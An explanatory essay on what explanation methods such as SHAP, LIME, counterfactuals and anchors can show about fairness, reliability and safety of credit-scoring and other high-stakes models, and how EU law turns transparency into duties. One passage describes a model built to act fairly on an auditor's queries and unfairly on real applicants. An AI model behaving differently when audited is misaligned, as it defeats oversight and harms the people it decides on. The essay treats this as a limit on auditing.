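# What explanation methods can establish about fairness, reliability and safety in high-stakes AI systems

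## What do explanation methods produce, and what would count as evidence?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that develops ways to explain why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Such methods are needed because training fits a function to past cases without anyone writing down its rule, and the rule is hard to read off afterwards when the function is a large neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and makers of self-driving vehicles to recognise what is on the road. Regulators, refused applicants and engineers all have reasons to ask whether these systems are fair, reliable or safe, and explanations seem a natural place to start.

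Some models, such as a short list of if-then rules or a points score, need no separate explanation because a person can read the whole decision rule directly. These are called interpretable models. For models that weren't designed to be readable, a separate procedure can compute a post-hoc explanation after training. This explanation may be a list of numbers, a coloured picture, a rule, an altered application form, or a paragraph of text, and its form strongly affects what it can be evidence of.

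### One refusal, explained several ways

A made-up credit model, small enough to check by hand, shows what the methods compute. It uses two facts about an applicant. H is 1 if the credit history is short and 0 otherwise; U is 1 if the applicant uses a large share of the available card limit and 0 otherwise. The estimated risk of default is

risk = 0.1 + 0.2H + 0.1U + 0.3HU

and the lender refuses applications above 0.5. An applicant with neither mark scores 0.1, one with only high card use 0.2, one with only a short history 0.3, and one with both 0.7. So the lender turns away only people with both. The last term of the formula is an interaction, a risk that appears when the two marks occur together and that belongs to neither alone.

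Those four scores are the complete behaviour of the model, so it counts as interpretable. A real credit model may have hundreds of inputs, and then people usually turn to a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. The best-known method of this kind is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from game theory. There the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP the players are the input features, and the payoff is the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. The value for feature *i* is

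$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* runs over the subsets that leave out *i*, and *v(S)* is the average output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in a reference population. The bracket is the change in *v* from adding feature *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The sum is therefore the average change from adding *i*, taken over all orderings.

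Suppose each mark occurs in half the population, independently of the other. The average score is then 0.325. Fixing H at 1 raises the average to 0.5, fixing U alone at 1 raises it to 0.45, and fixing both raises it to 0.7. The two features can be added in either order. Adding H first raises the score by 0.175 and adding it after U raises it by 0.25, so its SHAP value is the mean, 0.2125. For U the two increases are 0.125 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.1625. The two SHAP values sum to 0.375, which is 0.7 minus 0.325. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy it while also giving a missing feature no credit and never lowering a feature's credit when the model changes so that the feature contributes the same or more.

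The numbers invite a misreading. It is tempting to take 0.1625 as the amount by which the risk would fall if the applicant paid down the cards. That would leave a score of 0.5375 and a second refusal. In fact the score would drop to 0.3 and the lender would approve. Changing the credit history instead would bring it down to 0.2. Removing either feature reverses the refusal, and nobody could tell this from the SHAP values alone, since they share out the distance between this applicant and an average one. (They also change with the reference population, which matters for the reasons lenders give.)

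*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's output for a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, weights the copies by their closeness to the original, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few features. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly *g* matches the real model *f* in the neighbourhood π, and Ω penalises complexity. On the credit model, a linear fit that weights all four possible applicants equally gives 0.35 for H and 0.25 for U. It puts the refused applicant at 0.625 when the model's own score is 0.7, because no linear formula can reproduce an interaction at all four points. As the weighting narrows around the refused applicant, the coefficients move towards 0.5 and 0.4, which are the true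 drops from removing each feature. Someone has to choose the width of the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues also state that a good local match does not imply a good match for the model as a whole.

For neural networks, it takes less computation to calculate gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. In an image model, this gives one number per pixel, which software can display as a heat map. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, so it can be zero even for a feature that accounts for the entire difference in output between two inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient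 at 2 is zero. The paper's method, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. The attributions then add up to the difference between the two outputs, so with a baseline of 0 in this example, x gets the full 1.

Integrated gradients requires a choice of baseline; for object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues propose an all-black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys this family of methods and concludes that all of them depend on a choice of this kind. It gives a small example in which two attributions disagree though neither is wrong. When a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input, the only one that differs from the baseline.

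A counterfactual explanation states a changed input for which the model would have decided otherwise, without dividing credit for the decision among the inputs. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant refused on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The ideal counterfactual describes the "closest possible world" in which the result differs, so someone has to choose a measure of distance. The refused applicant in the credit model could get a different result either by paying down a card or by waiting several years for a longer history, and which counterfactual is closer depends on how one compares the two changes. Wachter and colleagues think that several counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. Their aim is to help the affected person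 understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time, which they stress does not require conveying the model's internal logic.

Rules instead state what would keep the decision the same. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as an if-then rule that holds for the case being explained and, with high probability, fixes the model's output whatever the other features are. Its precision is the share of cases under the rule that get the same output, and its coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. For the refused applicant, "short history" alone is a poor anchor, because only half of the people it covers are refused. "Short history and high card use" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of one quarter. Anchors are attractive because readers can see where the rule applies, whereas a list of attributions doesn't show where it holds. On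 real data from Lending Club, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a credit score of 649 or less was enough for their model to predict a bad loan. They note that such anchors describe the model on only part of the input space.

Language models produce something that resembles an explanation without any extra method. This is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Given the same application, a model might write that a short history combined with heavy card use suggests strain, and then recommend refusal. Nothing in how the model generates this text guarantees that it describes the computation that led to the recommendation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which is mostly about using language models to explain human choices, treats even faithfulness to the model's own computation as nontrivial to establish.

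Other researchers study the numbers inside the network instead of the text. They may train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the model's internal state. They may use a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses that state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They may also intervene by copying part of the state from one run into another (activation patching) or adding a chosen vector to it (activation steering), then check whether the output changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each result supports. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the state, but the model may not use it. A successful intervention shows that changing the state changes the output under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is the only mechanism,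 or the one at work in ordinary use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, though they attributed much of this to loose vocabulary.

The explanation also depends on the analyst's choices. Circuit analysis looks for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the results of many defensible versions of this analysis, all applied to one model's behaviour on one task. The most common conclusion, at 41 per cent of the results, was that the early layers were responsible, followed by the late layers at 28 per cent.

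### The claims an explanation might support

None of these outputs is yet a claim about fairness, reliability or safety. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) puts it well for attributions: they do not by themselves form a hypothesis about the model's behaviour, though they may serve as evidence for one. So the hypotheses need stating, and fairness needs the most care because people use the word for several incompatible things. Four definitions recur, here put in terms of lending:

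- Demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: among people who would in fact repay, the lender approves the same share of each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines it alongside the stricter criterion of equalized odds, which asks for the same among people who would default.
- Calibration: a score means the same in every group, so that of the people scored 0.3, about 30 per cent default whichever group they belong to. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) treats predictive value parity as a weaker version for yes-or-no decisions. In lending, that would mean that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group, and so do refused ones.
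- Counterfactual fairness: the prediction for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed to match.

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and calibration are definitions of fairness that compare groups, and they conflict when the groups repay at different rates. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, state the general result for demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. For approvals, the share of approved applicants who repay equals the share of good payers that the lender approves, times the group's repayment rate, divided by its approval rate. Suppose 800 people in one group of 1,000 would repay and 600 in another, and the lender approves 700 from each group, including 85 per cent of those who would repay. Demographic parity and equal opportunity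 both hold, but 680 of the 700 approved in the first group repay, about 97 per cent, against 510 of 700 in the second, about 73 per cent. Approval therefore indicates a different chance of repayment in each group, and while the other two criteria hold, only equal repayment rates would remove the difference. Anyone who offers an explanation as evidence that a model is fair therefore has to name the definition of fairness they are using.

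Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals and depends on assumptions about cause and effect. Changing the sex entered on an application form and rerunning the model does not show whether the model is counterfactually fair if sex has also affected the applicant's occupation and income, because the test leaves those unchanged.

A reliable model stays accurate on new data, including data somewhat unlike its training set. Developers measure part of this by testing the model on cases held back from training. The rest depends on whether the model relies on patterns that will persist after deployment. Held-back cases may not reveal this, because they may share the defect that makes a wrong cue work. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such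 as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. This pattern was an accident of how the messages were collected, and it would be useless for classifying posts from elsewhere.

A system is safe when the risk of harm from using it for a stated purpose under stated conditions is acceptably low. This depends on much more than the model. A vehicle whose camera software sometimes misses a pedestrian may still be safe if it travels at walking pace and has a second sensor and good brakes. Even with excellent average accuracy, a vehicle may be unsafe if its rare errors involve people crossing at night.

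### From an explanation to a claim

To argue from an explanation to any of these claims, someone has to establish that:

1. the explanation is faithful, meaning true to the model;
2. it is informative, meaning that it narrows down what the model does in cases other than the one explained;
3. what it reveals bears on the claim in question.

It is hard to judge from an explanation alone whether it is faithful to the model. If a heat map highlights the background of a photograph, the model may be using the background, or the explanation method may be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms. Later researchers have built a range of tests.

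A perfectly faithful explanation may still reveal little about anyone else. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this precise. Start with every function the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. Keep those that give the observed prediction. Then keep, from these, only the ones that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the functions that remain can produce fewer patterns of output on other cases than the functions that merely matched the prediction. Here is the credit model beside a different one, with the formula 0.4 − 0.25H − 0.35U + 0.9HU:

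| Applicant | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| High card use only | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Short history only | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Both marks | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the refused applicant, both models give SHAP values of 0.2125 and 0.1625, with the same average score of 0.325. Yet the alternative model rates people with neither a short history nor high card use as riskier than people with just one of the two, which any credit officer would want to know. The explanation still rules out some models, because any model of these two features that gives the applicant the same score and SHAP values, over the same reference population, must rate someone with only a short history exactly 0.1 higher than someone with only high card use. But it doesn't settle the risk of an applicant with neither, which could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

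Whether an explanation bears on a claim often depends on facts that no explanation contains. In a population split into two groups of equal size, high card use might occur in half of each group, and short histories in 30 per cent of one and 70 per cent of the other, independently of card use. Over the whole population, each mark would still occur in half the cases, independently of the other, so the refused applicant's SHAP values would not change. But the lender would refuse 15 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other. If short histories were equally common in both groups, it would refuse 25 per cent of each, and the explanation would be the same. Short history is acting as a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about group membership, and detecting this requires data on the groups. Even with those data, the gap in refusal rates establishes only a breach of demographic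 parity. Whether it also breaches equal opportunity depends on who would have repaid.

How much of this evidence someone needs depends on whether they want to find a fault or certify that there is none. Finding a fault is easier. A single explanation that points to "Posting" gives an engineer a lead, which they can check by deleting the word and running the classifier again. Even a method that is often wrong can be useful here, since the check catches its false alarms.

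A review of explanations that finds no fault gives no specific finding to check. If a fault affects one case in a thousand, a reviewer who inspects 300 explanations drawn at random has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no affected case. Even if the reviewer sees one, its explanation may look normal. The reviewer also cannot assume that the model behaves the same way outside the review. Popoola and Sheppard describe a model built to act fairly on an auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants, and conclude that explanation methods that use only inputs and outputs cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

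Certifying that a system lacks a fault requires evidence that covers the whole range of cases: a proof, a random sample large enough to bound the failure rate, or a rule short enough to read in full. For the original credit model, a four-row table is enough to establish that nobody with only one mark is refused. The table would not show that 0.7 is the right estimate for people with both marks, because that depends on how often they default.

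## How do principles and laws become requirements for explanation?

The principle of transparency is too vague to test an AI system against. Legislators first have to turn it into a legal duty. Lawyers and engineers then work out which properties an explanation needs to fulfil that duty, and someone chooses how to measure them. At every stage the earlier text leaves choices open, and whoever makes them decides what evidence the makers and users of a system must produce. In European law, these choices have mostly led to duties to describe a decision. Any evidence that the decision was fair or the system safe comes from other duties.

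### Explanation as one principle among several

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principle on transparency and explainability, organisations should give people plain information about the factors and logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful", and should give anyone harmed by the output enough information to challenge it. Fairness, safety and accountability fall under other principles, and the text doesn't present explanation as a way of demonstrating any of them. It also doesn't specify who judges feasibility. A lender whose model consists of several hundred decision trees might conclude that a plain account of its logic isn't feasible, and a regulator might reply that the lender could have chosen a different model.

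NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar division in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023). The framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as safety, reliability and the management of harmful bias. Each characteristic has its own measurement tasks, so an organisation that follows the framework evaluates bias separately from explaining the model.

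The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses the word "explanation" much more broadly. Its guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), written with the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Of these, a feature attribution or a counterfactual could supply only the rationale explanation. A fairness explanation covers what the organisation did to avoid bias and how it treated similar people. A safety and performance explanation covers the system's accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, and what the organisation did to ensure them.

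In the made-up credit model, a rationale explanation would include the applicant's short history and high card use. A fairness explanation would need each group's refusal rate and the lender's definition of fairness, and an attribution contains neither. The ICO's fairness and safety explanations are reports of design choices and tests, which are sensible to give people. But a company that has bought explanation software could easily assume it had covered all six of the ICO's explanation types when it had covered only the rationale type.

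### Whose decision is it?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes transparency an enforceable right. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to automated decision-making can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The right is tied to Article 22, which in principle prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

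Lending doesn't fit this wording neatly, because the company that computes the score often isn't the one that refuses the loan. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, assigns people to groups with comparable characteristics and predicts that they will behave as others in the group have. After a lender refused OQ a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

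The Court held that a score counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency wouldn't have to give the applicant an explanation, because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

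So the duty now applies to the company that knows how the score works. What counts as "strongly" must still be judged case by case. A score that settles nearly every application is covered, but it is less clear whether the duty applies when a bank combines the score with its own income checks and overrules it in, say, a fifth of cases.

### What makes information meaningful?

In the second case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a phone contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling of 27 February 2025. The full judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, also describes what happened when she asked for an explanation.

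The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency objected that this was a trade secret. It had told CK that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" and had given her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual profiling had led to the opposite result. In the terms used here, the explanation was unfaithful, and CK could suspect this only because it contradicted the refusal she had already received. If the agency had given her a plausible but wrong reason for a low score, she would have had nothing to compare it with.

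The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check the disclosure, the expert also wanted a list of scores computed under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This amounts to a test of faithfulness, because someone with the formula and enough scored cases could see whether the stated rule reproduces the results.

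The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that the person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

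Either counterfactual would give the refused applicant in the credit model what the Court suggested, but SHAP values alone wouldn't. The judgment doesn't specify how many counterfactuals a company must report, or which ones, so a lender might mention only the longer credit history, which is little use to someone who needs the money this year.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, but the judgment sets no test for it. The recipient gets a short, plain account and usually can't check it. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the recipient may see. A national rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's generally did, is incompatible with the GDPR. Supervisory authorities also have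 a general power to obtain the information they need from a company. Authorities and courts therefore have the means to check an explanation, but they may never look at a particular case unless someone complains.

Even a faithful explanation of this kind wouldn't show that the score was fair. The Court says the right exists to let people state their view and contest the decision. A GDPR recital, an interpretive passage without binding force of its own, does address discriminatory effects in scoring, calling for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to prevent them. These measures concern how a company builds and runs the system, and explaining CK's score to CK wouldn't fulfil them.

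### Consumer credit

A newer law, the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225), addresses lenders directly. Under Article 18(8) of the final text from the Council of the EU, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can obtain human intervention from the lender. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Under Article 18(9), a lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay and, if the assessment was automated, inform them of their right to human assessment and how to contest the result. National laws that implement the directive have had to apply since 20 November 2026.

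The trigger is wider than in Article 22 of the GDPR. The assessment only has to "involve" automated processing, so a lender can't escape the duty by having an employee approve each decision. On the other hand, the duty falls on the creditor, and in SCHUFA the Court observed that a lender using an outside score generally doesn't have the information needed to explain it. Such lenders will have to get more from their credit agencies or give explanations that stop at "your score was too low". It isn't obvious that the second option would count as a comprehensible account of the logic involved. (In the United States, lenders have a related but different duty, to state the principal reasons for a refusal in an adverse action notice.)

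The phrase "logic and risks" is also ambiguous. The risks might be those of automated scoring in general, such as errors in the data, or they might include the measured error rate for people like the applicant. The explanation would contain evidence about reliability only on the second reading.

The same article bars lenders from using special categories of data, such as ethnic origin and health, to assess creditworthiness. This protects applicants from direct use of those data, but it also means a lender's ordinary credit file won't contain the data on ethnic origin needed to test whether short history is acting as a proxy for it.

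### The AI Act's different audiences

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products and distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are standalone systems for uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and certain uses in courts. Others are safety components of products that already have their own EU safety laws.

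Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The oversight requirement assumes that a suitable explanation helps overseers notice errors, which needs to be tested in experiments.

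Article 86, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), gives affected people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for many refused loans the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive may apply instead.

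| Duty | Who must act | Whom it serves | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, including some credit agencies | Affected person | Description of how their data led to the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender | Applicant | Description of the assessment, and human review |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and auditors | Technical documentation, including test reports |
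| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Description of the system, with performance figures |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider and deployer | Human overseer | Ability to interpret the output and overrule it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | Description of the system's role and of the decision |

The technical documentation comes closest to evidence of fairness or safety, because it must include test results, with metrics for accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts. Separate articles cover managing risk, examining data for bias and achieving appropriate accuracy. Article 86 does not give applicants a right to see any of this material.

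The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added Article 4a, which bears on the proxy problem. It lets providers and deployers process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. So the legislature has accepted that some biases can't be found without information about group membership, even with good explanations of a model's outputs.

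The same regulation postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product-safety law. These dates mostly do not affect self-driving cars, because vehicle approval laws are in a part of Annex I to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are subject to them only after a significant change in design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

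It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in that chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the general date of application, which the amendment didn't change. That suggests people can already use the right. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. The exemption for systems already on the market also refers to the whole Act, which seems to include Article 86. The amended text supports both readings, so a person refused credit today would do better to rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

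### From a duty to a property

None of these articles mentions SHAP or any other explanation method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to connect the legal requirements to specific methods. From the methods that work on any type of model, they selected the ten that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys. One of the three, a legal expert, identified what each provision of the AI Act requires, and the team expressed those requirements as properties of an explanation.

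The properties of an explanation fall into three groups. Faithfulness includes crediting only features that influence the output, covering every relevant feature, and capturing the model's full rationale. Robustness includes giving similar explanations for similar cases and resisting manipulation. Complexity concerns how short or detailed the explanation is. For Article 86, Sovrano and colleagues require an explanation of the individual decision that is short, stable, and accurate about which features mattered, but they don't require it to capture the full rationale. For the technical documentation, they require a complete and detailed account of the model as a whole.

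They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property. To get a score for a given article, they divide the ratings by 5, take a weighted average within each group of properties, and average the groups:

$$S = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} \frac{\sum_{s \in p} \lambda_s \, q_s}{\sum_{s \in p} \lambda_s}$$

*R* is the set of property groups that the article requires, *q* is the method's rating on property *s* as a fraction of 5, and λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. A method gets no score if it explains the wrong thing. Methods that can explain only single decisions, such as LIME, are therefore out of the running for documentation of the whole model. For Article 86, the ratings and resulting scores of four methods are:

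| Method | Only relevant features | No relevant feature omitted | Stability | Resists manipulation | Brevity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14 and for the technical documentation. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build a set of rules, ranks second for both.

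The study is useful mainly because it makes its judgements explicit, so a reader can disagree with a particular one. Its ranking deserves less weight. Anchors ranks second for Article 86 despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, which the study treats as mandatory. The study averages its ratings, so Anchors' brevity makes up for this. A lawyer would normally expect failure on a mandatory requirement to rule a method out.

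The ratings are also weakly supported. ChatGPT produced the first estimates when instructed to compare the methods based on the literature, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised all of them. They didn't run any of the methods on a deployed system. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the ratings in the same way. Lowering Anchors' rating for brevity from 5 to 4 would move it from second place to fifth. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores aren't proof of compliance.

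Ranking SHAP first for a right that is supposed to help people contest decisions has a more basic problem. SHAP received the top rating for faithfulness, which concerns whether a method credits the right features. None of the properties measures whether recipients could use the explanation to contest a decision, for example by learning what would reverse a refusal. If the study had included such a property, the counterfactual method would presumably have done better.

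Fairness stops being a separate requirement at this stage of the translation. Sovrano and colleagues took their properties from a scheme that had a category for fairness, but they folded it into faithfulness, on the grounds that an explanation is good if it correctly reveals a model's discrimination. This is right as a standard for explanations, but it means that a high score doesn't show whether the model is fair. A discriminatory lender and a fair one could use the same method and receive the same score.

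Article 13 may not call for these methods at all. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that good information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits of performance can generally satisfy the requirement that deployers be able to interpret its output. On this view, a bank officer can interpret a score without any attribution if the officer knows that 30 per cent of applicants with a score of 0.3 default, and knows for which applicants the score is less accurate. Schnurr leaves the question of when a use needs an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation to guidance for particular fields. He wrote for a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, so some readers will give less weight to a conclusion that makes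 compliance cheaper. Still, the wording of Article 13 allows his reading, and an error rate may well be more useful than a list of contributions to an officer deciding how far to rely on a score.

Sovrano and colleagues excluded interpretable models used directly as predictors and compared only ways of explaining models that someone had already decided not to make readable, so their ranking can't help with Schnurr's choice between a readable model and a post-hoc method.

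### From a property to a test

The European Union intended technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. In its 2026 regulation, it gives the delay in those standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Without the standards, a provider that wants to show its explanations are stable, for example, has to decide how similar two applicants must be, how far their explanations may differ, and how many pairs to compare.

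Those decisions aren't purely technical. If the refused applicant in the credit model pays down the card, the SHAP value for short history falls from 0.2125 to 0.1375, although the history hasn't changed. A tester who counts paying down the card as a small change in the input will mark the explanation as unstable. But the value falls because the model gives a short history less weight when card use is low, so a method that kept the value constant would be more stable and less faithful to the model.

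## How is it tested whether an explanation is true to the model?

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model behaves on a given input. This is hard to test because there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the correct explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" on real-world data because it depends on what the trained model relies on, which nobody knows in advance. Human judgement is a poor substitute, because a heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks right even if the model recognised the species from the branch. So testers mostly change the input or the model and observe the effect on the output or the explanation.

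### Three measures

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, start from three existing measures. All of them use a score *s(x)*, such as the probability that the model assigns to the output being explained. Infidelity applies to attributions:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

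*I* is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses, and φ is the list of attributions. Their product is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the inner bracket is the drop that actually occurs. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two drops, so lower is better.

The other two measures apply to a rationale *R*, a set of features singled out as important, often those with the highest attributions.

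$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R}) \qquad\qquad \text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The input $x^{R}$ keeps only the features in the rationale *R*, and $x^{\setminus R}$ deletes them. If the rationale is enough to support the output, keeping it alone should barely lower the score, so a low sufficiency value is good, despite the name. If the output depends on the rationale, deleting it should lower the score a lot, so a high comprehensiveness value is good.

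Even within one measure, the tester's choices can change which explanation scores better, as the made-up credit model shows. Suppose that deleting a mark means setting it to 0. For the refused applicant, LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood gives 0.5 and 0.4, the true drops in risk from deleting each mark alone. If the tester deletes one mark at a time, LIME's infidelity is therefore zero, while the SHAP values of 0.2125 and 0.1625 have an infidelity of about 0.07. If the tester instead deletes both marks together, the risk falls by 0.6. LIME predicts a drop of 0.9 and SHAP predicts 0.375, so SHAP has the smaller error.

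Different measures can also contradict each other outright. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four on-off features, all of them on in the case being explained, and a score of 20. Switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three attributions, and use the top two features of each as its rationale:

| Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
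|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attributions in the top row perfectly predict the effect of deleting any single feature, but they come last on both of the other measures because the features interact. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the other three are present, but keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a score of just 1 out of 20. The model isn't especially strange, since switching a feature on never lowers its score.

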